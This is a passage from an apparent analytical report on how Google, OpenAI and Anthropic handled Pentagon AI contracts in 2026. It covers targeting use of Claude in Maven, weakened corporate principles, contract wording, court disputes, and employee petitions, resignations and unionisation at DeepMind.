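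The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that Central Command uses Palantir's Maven Smart System, in which Claude and other AI tools generate targets, rank them by importance and help match weapons to them. Central Command struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That day a missile hit an elementary school in Minab and killed at least 120 children, according to Amnesty International. Several investigations concluded that the missile was probably an American Tomahawk. By June the Pentagon was still investigating and had not publicly accepted responsibility.

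When Bloomberg asked Amodei that month about Claude's part in the strike, he said that "we don't know exactly how these models were used". He added that he thought the military had obeyed Anthropic's principle that a human makes the final decision. The Next Web objects that he could not know this without knowing how the military had used the model.

The objection is right about the individual strike, because Amodei could not know what an officer saw before approving this target, or whether Claude had put the school on a list. He may have known that officers have to approve targets in Maven, and was presumably relying on that. Even a record of the approval might not have told him much. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who created Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the system, has warned that adding Claude could dilute the role of human judgement.

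Anthropic's leaders thus knew which product contained Claude, roughly what that product was for, and what the contract prohibited. They could also read press reports. But they could not find out from their own systems whether Claude had helped choose a particular target, so they could not have told a researcher who asked.

The main difference from 1945 is that only the customer has a record of how the model is used. Szilard didn't know the target list because his superiors chose not to tell him, but an AI lab could tell its staff everything it knows and they still wouldn't know how the customer used its model. The lab chose to sell its model on those terms, so it is partly responsible for its own ignorance. Many more researchers are now in the same position. In May 2026, according to the German broadcaster DW, the Pentagon signed agreements to put AI from seven more companies, including OpenAI,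 Google and Microsoft, on its classified networks.

### What companies keep from their own staff

AI companies also keep the older kind of secret, in which managers know the purpose of the work and most workers don't. In August 2018 the journalist Ryan Gallagher revealed that Google was developing a censored search engine for China, code-named Dragonfly. He reported that only a few hundred of Google's 88,000 employees knew about it, and that some of them had heard they could lose their jobs for discussing it with colleagues outside the project.

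About 1,400 Google employees signed a letter protesting Dragonfly, the company's planned search engine for China. They wrote in the letter, which the New York Times obtained, that they "do not have the information required to make ethically-informed decisions about our work". This applied both to the people building Dragonfly and to those who had never heard of it. An engineer who improved Google's ordinary search engine could not tell whether Dragonfly would use the improvement. Google could have told its engineers, since it was designing Dragonfly itself.

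The people who label training data may know even less. Project Maven needed labelled images to teach software to recognise objects in drone footage, and Google's part in it set off a staff protest in 2018. In 2019 the journalist Lee Fang reported that some of the labelling had gone to gig workers who found small online jobs through a company called Figure Eight, some for as little as a dollar an hour. They did not know who wanted the labels or why. The machine operators at Oak Ridge had at least known from badges and posters that they were doing secret war work, while someone labelling pictures at home had no reason to suspect a secret.

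OpenAI's internal rules come closer to compartmentalization. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the company had restricted information about new models to limited groups of staff, a practice known as "tenting". People working on a model code-named Strawberry had to check that a colleague was in the same "tent" before discussing it in shared offices. OpenAI was worried about espionage, particularly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model that January. There is no sign that OpenAI meant to hide military uses from its staff, but rules against spies can have that effect anyway, as Groves's did. Staff who get used to not asking about another team's model may also be slower to ask about a customer.

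In April 2026, some Google staff learned from outside sources that the company had signed a deal with the Pentagon. More than 600 employees had signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified AI work. Turner says that Google never announced the deal internally, and that he found out at 11:45 one night from a group on Signal, a messaging app. His is only one account, and other employees may have heard from their managers. But he had spent two months trying to stop the deal and would probably have noticed an announcement. Staff could have learned from an announcement that the deal existed and what it allowed, but not what the military would later use Gemini for.

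## What have AI companies told their staff about military use?

Turner recalls that a month before he learned of Google's deal from a Signal group, senior managers were telling him that Google's leaders cared about these issues too and would not sign an all-lawful-uses deal. He wrote a memo explaining why he thought they would, but it does not seem to have persuaded anyone. AI companies have given many assurances of this kind since 2014. The public ones are dated, so anyone can compare them with what the companies did next.

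### How Google's promises shrank

The oldest and broadest promise dates from 2014, when DeepMind's founders sold their company to Google. Demis Hassabis, who still runs DeepMind, has said the sale agreement specified that none of its technology would be "used for military or intelligence purposes", according to Turner in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. The wording comes from Hassabis's account, not from a published contract.

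The 2014 condition made sense while DeepMind was a separate research company in London. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, and the combined division now builds Gemini, Google's main AI product. To honor the condition after the merger, Google would have had to withhold Gemini from every army and intelligence agency. The condition seems to have lapsed without any announcement.

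Google made its second promise to all its staff in June 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI Principles that listed applications Google would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose or use was to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people" and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Pichai wrote in the same post that Google would keep working with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training, so an employee who took the principles as a promise to avoid the armed forces had misread them.

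The weapons exclusion was also narrower than it sounded. A general-purpose model's principal purpose is not to injure anyone, so Google could have argued that the 2018 text allowed it to sell Gemini to the Pentagon, at least until somebody built the model into a targeting system. The same year, DeepMind and Hassabis personally signed a pledge that was harder to get around, promising to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

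On 4 February 2025 Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, announced new principles that replaced the exclusions for weapons and surveillance with a general test of whether a project's likely benefits substantially outweighed its foreseeable risks. They argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on goals including national security.

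In a later interview, Hassabis said that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner points out that this can't be true, because Hassabis had himself announced changes to them. The most charitable reading is that Hassabis meant Google still weighed benefits against harms, as it had before 2025. But employees could no longer point to a list of things that Google would not build, as they could in 2018, and could only hope that the weighing came out right. Turner raised the discrepancy in an internal channel, where many colleagues said they were disappointed.

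When the managers gave their assurances in March 2026, there was already reason to doubt them. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a court's account of the dispute. By late February, the press was reporting that Google was close to accepting such wording for classified work. Anyone who said in March that Google would not sign was therefore predicting that Pichai would turn down the Pentagon. Turner does not name the managers, and it is unclear whether any of them took part in the negotiations.

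Google signed the deal in late April. Afterwards it told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the US military and planned to continue, according to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026). A second Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan anonymously that the memo did not explicitly acknowledge the deal and that many colleagues still had not heard of it. This supports Turner's claim that Google never announced the deal internally.

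### Why "should not" does not bind

The April agreement allows the Pentagon to use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". According to the agreement, Google's technology "is not intended for", and "should not be used for", mass surveillance inside the United States or autonomous weapons that lack appropriate human oversight. Legal experts have said that this wording places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon.

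Part of the reason is the wording. A party breaks a contract by failing to do something it promised, and lawyers usually mark promises with "shall", "must" or "will". "Should" normally expresses a recommendation, and a customer who ignores a recommendation has not broken the contract. "Is not intended for" is weaker still, because it describes only the seller's intention, so a buyer who uses the product for something else has not broken a promise.

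Courts sometimes read "should" as a command when the rest of a contract supports that reading, but the rest of Google's contract supports the opposite one. On the day the news broke, Turner wrote that Google "affirms it can't veto usage" and commits to modifying its safety filters when the government asks. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research institute LawAI, also reads the filter clause as requiring Google to remove any safeguard that stops the government from doing something lawful.

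Under the recommendation, autonomous weapons are acceptable with "appropriate" oversight, but the wording as reported leaves open who judges what is appropriate. In practice, the officers using the system will decide.

A firmer clause might have made a difference, even though Google probably can't see what happens on a classified network. The Pentagon evidently thought such clauses mattered, since it fought hard to remove two binding ones that Anthropic could not enforce either. Military lawyers read contracts before approving a use, and a breach that becomes public gives the supplier grounds to leave. Google's weaker wording still lets managers truthfully tell a worried engineer that the contract addresses both mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

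### OpenAI's two staff meetings

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned the use of its models for "military and warfare". The company then deleted the phrase in an update that it said made the policy clearer, and The Intercept noticed two days later. The new policy still banned users from developing weapons or harming people. OpenAI said the old ban would have ruled out work it approved of, such as cybersecurity tools it was building with the Pentagon's research agency. By the end of 2024, it had also agreed to work with Anduril, a weapons maker, on defences against drones.

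On the afternoon of 27 February 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a staff meeting that an agreement with the Pentagon might be emerging. *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026) draws on an attendee and a summary of the meeting. According to this account, Altman said that OpenAI would build its own "safety stack", meaning the technical and human controls between the model and its users, and that if the model refused a task, the government would not force OpenAI to make it comply. He also reportedly said that the model would run only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones, and that the government was willing to write OpenAI's red lines into the contract, including one against using AI to power autonomous weapons.

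Altman announced the deal a few hours after staff had heard it was possible, which left them part of an afternoon to react. His public description of the red lines also differed from what he had reportedly told them. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn’t ‘get to make operational decisions’*, an ABC News report, quotes him as naming "human responsibility for the use of force, including for autonomous weapon systems". That wording allows autonomous weapons as long as a human is responsible for them. A commander who switches on a swarm of drones and lets them choose their targets could be responsible in this sense. Goldman's account of the meeting is second-hand, so Altman may have used the looser phrase there too, but an employee who went home on Friday believing that OpenAI had ruled out autonomous weapons was probably mistaken.

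After several days of criticism, Altman conceded that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", and on Monday he published an addition stating that the system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of Americans. This is a promise, unlike Google's "should not", but "intentionally" leaves room for surveillance that officials call incidental. OpenAI said the addition also covered personal data bought from commercial brokers. Legal experts told Nolan that the government can lawfully buy such data and feed it to an AI system. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement.

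Gold notes in *Some OpenAI staff are fuming about its Pentagon deal* that the addition did not mention autonomous weapons. She also reports that Jasmine Wang, who works on AI safety at OpenAI, asked for independent legal counsel to analyse the new text. Most of Wang's colleagues were probably also unsure what the company had agreed to, since even a safety specialist wanted a lawyer's analysis.

Altman met the staff again on Tuesday 3 March and told them, "You do not get to make operational decisions," according to NDTV's *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions*, a syndicated Bloomberg story. He said the Pentagon would listen to OpenAI's expertise on what the technology could do, but did not want its opinion on whether a particular military action was a good idea. Employees might think the strike on Iran was good and the invasion of Venezuela bad, he said, but "you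 don't get to weigh in on that."

Altman's message was unwelcome, but it described the staff's position more accurately than Compton had to the Met Lab in June 1945, when he invited suggestions on a question the Interim Committee had already answered. Altman's examples slightly missed the point, because they were individual operations such as air strikes, which few of his critics wanted to approve. They were asking about categories of use, which a supplier can specify in a contract, as OpenAI said it had done.

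His earlier assurance about refusals is harder to assess because of the disputed clause on "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI maintains that it rejected the clause, in which case the assurance may be sound. But if the clause was in force, the assurance meant little, because the government has no need to override a model that hardly ever refuses.

### Anthropic's two red lines

Anthropic never promised to stay out of military work. In June 2024 it announced exceptions to its usage policy that let selected government agencies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence. Its other restrictions remained, including those on designing or using weapons and on malicious cyber operations. That November it announced a partnership with Palantir and Amazon to supply Claude to American intelligence and defence agencies.

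The restrictions then loosened, and by January 2026 the Pentagon objected to only two bans, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". An employee who concluded from the 2024 announcement that Claude would have nothing to do with weapons would have been wrong. Claude was part of Maven, the targeting system that Central Command used in Iran. This did not necessarily violate either ban, because officers still had to approve the targets. Gold found that some OpenAI employees were annoyed, with some reason, to see Anthropic treated as heroic when its years of work with Palantir had attracted little scrutiny.

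Here are the three companies' terms on the disputed uses, as far as outsiders know them:

| Company | Domestic surveillance | Autonomous weapons | Control of safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before the dispute | Prohibits "mass surveillance of Americans" | Prohibits "lethal autonomous warfare" | Anthropic trains the model but can't alter it once installed |
| OpenAI, after the March 2026 addition | "Shall not be intentionally used" on Americans | "Human responsibility for the use of force" | OpenAI, by Altman's account |
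| Google, April 2026 | "Should not be used for" mass surveillance | "Should not be used for" them without appropriate human oversight | Google changes filters at the government's request |

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until the 27th to accept terms allowing all lawful uses. Amodei refused on the 26th. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had never before given to an American company. Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) reports that Hegseth initially said military contractors could do no business with Anthropic. By April, according to the trade site MeriTalk, contractors were barred only from using Claude in their Pentagon work, and Anthropic could still work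 with other agencies.

The Pentagon had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which have disagreed. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin struck down one designation on 27 August. She noted that the Pentagon kept seeking work with Anthropic after calling it dangerous, which did not suggest "a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur" (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). In Washington, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1 on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop Claude from doing work that the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

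That reasoning matters to researchers at every AI lab, because trained refusals are almost the only influence they keep over how their models are used on a classified network. The majority accepted that the possibility of a supplier using this influence can justify excluding it.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse wrote that the court would probably grant it because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

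The Pentagon has replaced Claude, though it took longer than planned. Its order of 6 March allowed 180 days, until early September. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on 11 September officials were still moving classified work to other models and expected to finish by October. In mid-October Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said on CBS that the Pentagon no longer used Anthropic's models and that the change had not disrupted operations. *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (Belfiore, 2026) points out that Sankar was speaking as a military contractor, so he had a reason to say that the switch went smoothly.

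### The case for deferring to government

Hegseth wrote that American troops would "never be held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech". There is a serious argument for his position. In a democracy the armed forces answer to elected leaders, and Altman and Amodei were not elected. If a supplier can forbid uses that the law allows, a private company is making military policy, and people who like Anthropic's red lines might not like the next supplier's. The four physicists on the Scientific Panel conceded a related point in 1945, when they said they had no special competence in political and military questions.

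Limits on military use also raise a practical problem, because an officer in the middle of an operation can't wait for a supplier's lawyers to decide whether a use is allowed. A senior official told Axios that it was often unclear what would count as mass surveillance or a fully autonomous weapon. The official thought it unworkable for the Pentagon to negotiate individual uses with Anthropic, or to have Claude unexpectedly block one.

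People inside the companies also argue that democracies need these tools. Hassabis and Manyika made this case when they changed Google's principles, and an OpenAI employee told Gold that many colleagues saw a need to support the government while the United States competes with China. Altman added that governments should work with labs that enforce safety standards, because otherwise they will work with labs that have fewer protections. The Pentagon did have another option, since Elon Musk's xAI had accepted its terms.

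The democratic argument is strong against a company that wants to approve operations, but weaker against one that declines to sell a product for certain purposes, because the government can buy from someone else, as it did. The argument also depends heavily on the word "lawful". Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) reports the counter-argument that Congress did not have AI in mind when it wrote the surveillance laws. The Pentagon can already collect social media posts and gun permits, and AI could turn such data into a profile of almost anyone. Where the law has not caught up with AI, all-lawful-uses terms leave the decision to executive branch officials rather than the elected legislature.

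The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. If so, Anthropic's two clauses would have restricted it little. The Pentagon also accepted limits from OpenAI hours after rejecting Anthropic's. Perhaps OpenAI's limits were weaker, as the wording on weapons suggests, or officials objected to Anthropic more than to its limits. A member of OpenAI's national security staff told colleagues on 27 February that Amodei had offended the Pentagon's leaders, partly with his blog posts.

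Even if a company is right to defer to the government, that doesn't justify giving its staff vague assurances, because it can tell them plainly that it is deferring.

### Trust or governance?

Hassabis told his biographer that when he sold DeepMind he had wanted to ensure safety "in a way that would be trustless", meaning through a structure that would work whoever was in charge. He tried for years to give DeepMind a semi-independent legal status, but Google refused. He then focused on "creating real trust" with Google's leaders, so that he would be part of the discussion when a safety issue came up.

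Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the opposing view in the title of an essay, *Trust is not Governance*. Turner reached the same conclusion independently. He argues that Hassabis was involved in the 2025 revision and the 2026 deal, yet the deal contained no binding concession to the employees who had raised ethical concerns. He accepts that Hassabis may have prevented something worse, but thinks there would be more visible results if Hassabis's involvement had given him much influence.

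That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because influence in private meetings leaves few traces. Google also stopped bidding for a military drone contract, apparently after an ethics review, so objections inside the company do sometimes succeed. Hassabis has a good argument against formal structures: board members face the same pressure as everyone else when a decision matters. OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss Altman in November 2023, then took him back within five days after most of the staff threatened to leave.

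Turner argues that structures can at least make a company's retreat visible. He wrote a 25-page proposal for a review body at Google that would advise on sensitive contracts. Pichai could have overruled the body, but a yearly report to AI staff would have disclosed any such decision, and nobody could have dissolved the body without notice. Hassabis passed the proposal to senior policy staff, who never gave Turner a verdict. Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his proposed contract terms, but Google would then have had to choose openly between the terms and the deal.

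Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon supports both sides to some extent. Anthropic kept its red lines because Amodei refused to give them up, and a different chief executive might have agreed to. But the red lines were also binding contract terms, so the Pentagon had to ask for their removal, and the request became public. Google, by contrast, could delete its own principles without asking anyone.

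Hassabis has called for a standards body within the US government to oversee the leading labs, as *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age* describes. Such a body might restrain companies, but it would be poorly suited to restraining the government that ran it. Employees also have less protection than investors. When Anthropic prepared to sell shares, it had to warn buyers that it could lose revenue and customers because of government actions, as Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports. Securities law punishes companies that mislead investors about such risks, but no comparable law requires a company to tell its engineers that an old promise about weapons no longer holds.

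### False assurances and failed ones

An assurance is false, and counts as deception, if the speaker knew, or could easily have known, that it was untrue at the time. If the speaker meant it but the company later gave way, the assurance has failed but was not deceptive, although staff end up just as wrong.

Google's 2018 principles look sincere because Google gave up business over them. It let the Maven contract lapse, and that October it dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles. It also lacked some of the required security certifications. Anthropic has given up more to keep its two red lines. The managers who reassured Turner in March 2026 may also have been sincere, but they presented a guess about Pichai as knowledge when the news already suggested otherwise.

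Hassabis's claim that nothing had changed comes closest to a false assurance. It contradicted a document he had helped to write, though any employee could check the old text, which was public. Altman's statement about autonomous weapons would be more serious if he told staff that the contract would rule out such weapons, because staff could not read the contract. Settling that would require a recording of the meeting and the full agreement.

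Government pressure excuses the companies less than it might seem to. Google signed in April 2026 knowing what had happened to Anthropic, which fairly counts as pressure. But Google had removed its exclusions for weapons and surveillance in February 2025, almost a year before Hegseth's order on contracts, so it had no published rule against weapons when the Pentagon issued its ultimatum. OpenAI dropped its military ban two years before the order, and Anthropic had loosened most of its restrictions before any public threat. The companies had commercial reasons for these changes, and some of their leaders believed in the work.

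## What have protests by AI workers changed?

Google published its AI Principles in 2018, after thousands of employees protested over Project Maven, and deleted the passages on weapons and surveillance less than seven years later. The protest remains the best-known case of AI workers changing their company's military business. But the employees won less than people tend to remember, and nothing Google employees tried in 2026 worked as well.

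### What Google staff heard about Maven

In September 2017 Google agreed to supply software for Maven that would label vehicles, buildings and other objects in drone footage, so that Air Force analysts would not have to find them by eye. Most employees learned of the contract from the press in March 2018. Managers then tried to reassure them. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told a company meeting that the contract was "only" for $9 million. Executives said the tools served non-offensive tasks and would help save lives, according to Firstpost.

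Google's defence sales team had described a bigger deal. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) quotes messages from September 2017 in which Aileen Black, a member of the team, put Google's share at $15 million over 18 months and wrote that "as the program grows expect spend is budgeted at 250 M per year". The Intercept interprets the $250 million as Google's expected revenue, but Black may have meant the Pentagon's total spending on Maven, of which Google would get only part.

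Greene's $9 million is hard to reconcile with Black's $15 million, unless Greene was counting only the money the Pentagon had committed so far. More importantly, staff heard about a minor contract, but not that the people selling it saw it as a way into a market worth billions. Black called Maven "directly related" to the Pentagon's plan to move its data to the cloud, and was delighted that the Pentagon was speeding up Google's security certification.

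The leaked documents are less damaging on the question of purpose. According to an internal timeline, a Google team visited an air base in October 2017 to meet the analysts who would use the software. Nothing in the published extracts suggests that the software would choose targets or fire anything. But an analyst who uses it to spot a truck may report the location to someone who then bombs it, so "non-offensive" described only the software's own task and not how its results might be used. A year after the news broke, The Intercept (2019) was still trying to find out which "38 classes of objects" the software looked for.

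Groves had kept workers uninformed mainly to keep information from the enemy, but Google wanted to keep its deal from journalists, and it didn't tell its staff either. Fei-Fei Li, the chief scientist of Google Cloud, warned colleagues that the deal would be "red meat to the media". The contract ran through another company, ECS Federal, and Black wrote that the Pentagon would not mention Google without its approval. Black also predicted that the news would leak and asked, "Wouldn't it be best to have it released on our terms?", but Google never released it.

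### What the Maven petition won

The petitioners wanted Sundar Pichai to cancel the project and adopt a policy against using Google technology in warfare, according to the Associated Press' *Reports* (2018). About 3,000 people had signed by April and more than 4,000 by the start of June, roughly one in twenty Google employees. At least a dozen resigned.

On 1 June Greene told the cloud division that "there will be no follow-on to Maven", as Bloomberg's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) reports. Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018) reproduces a fuller account from the technology site Gizmodo, in which Greene said Google would not choose to pursue Maven now because the backlash had been terrible for the company. This is unusually good evidence that a protest worked, since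 the executive responsible for the contract gave the backlash as the reason. "Backlash" presumably included bad press as well as the petition, but much of the bad press was about the petition.

Google, however, kept working on the contract until it ran out in March 2019, and then another company took over. In an email The Intercept (2019) obtained that month, Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, said the new supplier, which he did not name, would use Google's ordinary cloud computing for part of the work. Google's internal ethics review had approved the arrangement. The Intercept soon linked Maven to the weapons maker Anduril, and Palantir later built the Maven system that Central Command used in Iran.

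Google's staff got the company's engineers out of Maven, but not all of its computers, and the Pentagon got its software anyway. The protest succeeded for signers who did not want to help build a targeting tool, but not for any who hoped there would be no such tool.

Google adopted a weaker policy than the protesters had asked for. Its AI Principles excluded weapons but allowed other military work. In December 2022 Google won a share of a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. By the time the Pentagon wanted Gemini for its classified networks, Google had dropped the weapons exclusion.

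### Three appeals in 2026

Organising had become harder by then. Laura Nolan, an engineer who had resigned over Maven, told the reporter Beatrice Nolan that Google had responded to that protest by cracking down on internal communication, closing many mailing lists and its internal social network. In late February, Turner posted a message about the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic in a Google DeepMind discussion channel, and more than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart. He believed that Google disapproved of open organising in large channels, so he noted who had reacted and wrote to them privately.

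Google staff then made or joined three appeals within about two months:

| Date | Appeal | Demand | Signers | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late February | Petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist | Help stop any deal that crosses red lines like Anthropic's | About 250 | Dean signed the court brief below |
| 9 March | Brief in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon | Recognise Anthropic's technical and policy concerns as legitimate | 18 from Google DeepMind, and others from OpenAI | Google filed no brief of its own, though Microsoft did |
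| Late April | Letter to Pichai | Refuse classified AI work | More than 600, later about 1,000 | Google signed the deal |

Turner petitioned Dean because he thought Google could cope with losing a hundred engineers but not the co-leader of the Gemini project. Dean had signed the 2018 pledge against supporting lethal autonomous weapons and had publicly criticised the government's immigration raids. Turner hoped Dean would tell Pichai that he could not stay at Google if it accepted an all-lawful-uses deal. They met for lunch on 17 March, and Turner brought the 25-page proposal for a review body. He suggested that Dean head the body, but Dean did not take up the idea. Turner has kept the rest of the conversation private. He infers from the lack of binding limits in the final contract that Dean never threatened to leave, but Pichai might have heard such a threat and signed anyway.

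The brief was an unusual step for employees of a rival company. The nonprofit Protect Democracy organised it, and the signers supported Anthropic as individual experts. Judge Lin ruled largely for Anthropic in August, but she had the government's contradictory statements as evidence, and there is no sign that the brief was decisive.

The demands also varied. In the petition to Dean, staff asked only for limits like Anthropic's, including one against the surveillance of Americans. Turner, who is American, later regretted leaving everyone else out. The April letter asked Google to refuse all classified work, and Turner signed it although he disagreed with where it set the limit. Google agreed to neither demand, so asking for less does not seem to have helped.

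The April military letter had far fewer signers than the Maven petition, even though the workforce had roughly doubled. Some of the difference is due to ignorance, since an anonymous DeepMind researcher told Nolan that some colleagues had not heard of the letter because Google had said so little about the deal. Employees were also worried about layoffs. In July union leaders delivered a petition to Pichai for protection against them, which had more than four times as many signers as the military letter, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026).

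### Effects short of stopping a deal

Even so, the Maven protest was still affecting Google's relations with the Pentagon. In March 2026 the New York Times reported that some officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven in 2018. A former official told the paper that the brief for Anthropic had added to this concern by reminding people that Google might agree to wide use of its AI and then back out. Turner, who had recruited Dean and nearly half of the other Google signers, believes he contributed to the hesitation.

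The officials' wariness lasted longer than Google's weapons exclusion, but they still signed with Google about six weeks later. Their wariness may even have worked against the staff, because a supplier with a reputation for backing out has a reason to offer terms that make backing out harder. Google did agree that it could not veto uses and would change its filters on request, though nobody has reported that it accepted these terms because of its reputation.

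Google also withdrew from a Pentagon competition to develop drone swarm technology after an internal ethics review. Google had expanded such reviews after Maven, so the withdrawal may be a delayed result of the 2018 protest, and a more lasting one than the published principles. But a reviewer can tell what a drone swarm is for, whereas terms that allow all lawful uses give Google no particular use to weigh, as Turner points out.

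OpenAI also made a concession. According to Nolan, its February deal set off dissent among staff and a customer boycott of ChatGPT, and within days Altman added the clause about surveillance of Americans. It is impossible to say how much of this was due to employees, because customers could also put pressure on OpenAI by quickly cancelling their subscriptions, and the company would see the cancellations that day.

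### Resignations

Three people have said publicly that they left Google in 2026 over its military work. Turner could no longer bring himself to work after the deal and left without another job. René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for Android platform security, resigned in June. Collins (2026) reports in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* that Mayrhofer considered the decision "unavoidable".

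Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, followed in October. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing power through electricity grids. She began to have doubts when she learned about Project Nimbus, Google's contract to supply cloud and AI services to Israel, including its military. The day after the Pentagon deal became public, she stopped working, using sick leave and holiday. She told Biddle that she did not want to help build technology that "automatically makes it easier to escalate the brutality of war".

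Liguori's case shows that people can learn the purpose of their work even when the work itself doesn't change. Her grid project was peaceful and, as far as anyone knows, stayed that way, but she changed her view of Google and of where general-purpose AI developed there might end up. In her farewell letter she objected to the entire race to deploy AI agents, so Google could not have kept her just by withdrawing from one contract.

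Dean had also left Google by early August, although Pichai tried to keep him. Turner welcomed the departure as consistent with the 2018 pledge, but no public evidence connects it with the Pentagon deal, and Dean may have had other reasons to leave after a quarter of a century.

None of these departures is known to have changed a military contract, but Liguori's did put pressure on Google over its employment terms. She published the terms for DeepMind researchers, which barred them for life from disparaging the company. By her account, no other leading AI lab has so strict a clause. The clause limits what outsiders can learn, and it puts researchers who leave in a similar position to Rotblat, who had to promise not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving Los Alamos. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) describes growing frustration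 with the clause in DeepMind's London offices. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that the company now wants to amend the contracts, including those already signed.

### The union at DeepMind

Some of DeepMind's London staff want a more permanent source of influence than a petition. According to WIRED, their campaign began in February 2025, when Google removed the weapons exclusion. In early May 2026 they asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, lists what they wanted:

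- an end to the use of Google's AI by the American and Israeli militaries
- the return of the old commitment on weapons and surveillance
- an independent ethics body
- a right for individuals to refuse projects on moral grounds

The Communication Workers Union reported that 98 percent of its members at DeepMind had voted to request recognition. But only members could vote, and people who join a union usually want it recognised, so the result is weak evidence of what the rest of the staff wanted. Organisers also talked about "research strikes", in which people would stop working on core products such as Gemini.

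Google refused voluntary recognition on 19 May but agreed to talks through ACAS, a state-backed conciliation service. This opened a 20-working-day period that the two sides could extend. If the talks failed, the unions could apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, which can compel an employer to recognise a union, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026). In *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026), the Communication Workers Union welcomed the offer and said it expected a formal ballot within months.

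The talks failed. On 12 November the unions applied to the committee, asking it to confirm that they had enough support to hold a ballot. WIRED saw the application, and Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026) summarises WIRED's report. John Chadfield, the union's national officer for technology, complained that managers had sent the matter to the personnel department, which treated it as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google DeepMind replied that it had acted in good faith and had listened to employees on both sides. The Met Lab's scientists also had an official channel in 1945 and got little from it, but the DeepMind staff can appeal to a body their sponsor does not control.

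From April 2026, British law made it easier for unions to win recognition through the Central Arbitration Committee, according to Clarkslegal's *Trade Union Law Changes from April 2026*. Another change gave unions a right to enter workplaces. Stan (2026), in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*, reports that Google agreed to let a third union, Prospect, recruit in those offices.

The ballot had not taken place by 1 December. It would cover between 1,000 and 1,200 people, and the unions could well win it. But winning would not oblige Google to discuss the Pentagon, because when the committee imposes recognition, the employer normally has to bargain only over pay, hours and holiday. Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind described the request in those terms when it turned it down. Steinhorn reports that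 management is now making the same legal argument against bargaining over contracts and technologies. The right to refuse a project is perhaps the easiest demand to win, because it concerns an employee's own duties. Google would have to grant the others voluntarily, or the union would have to pressure it to agree.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

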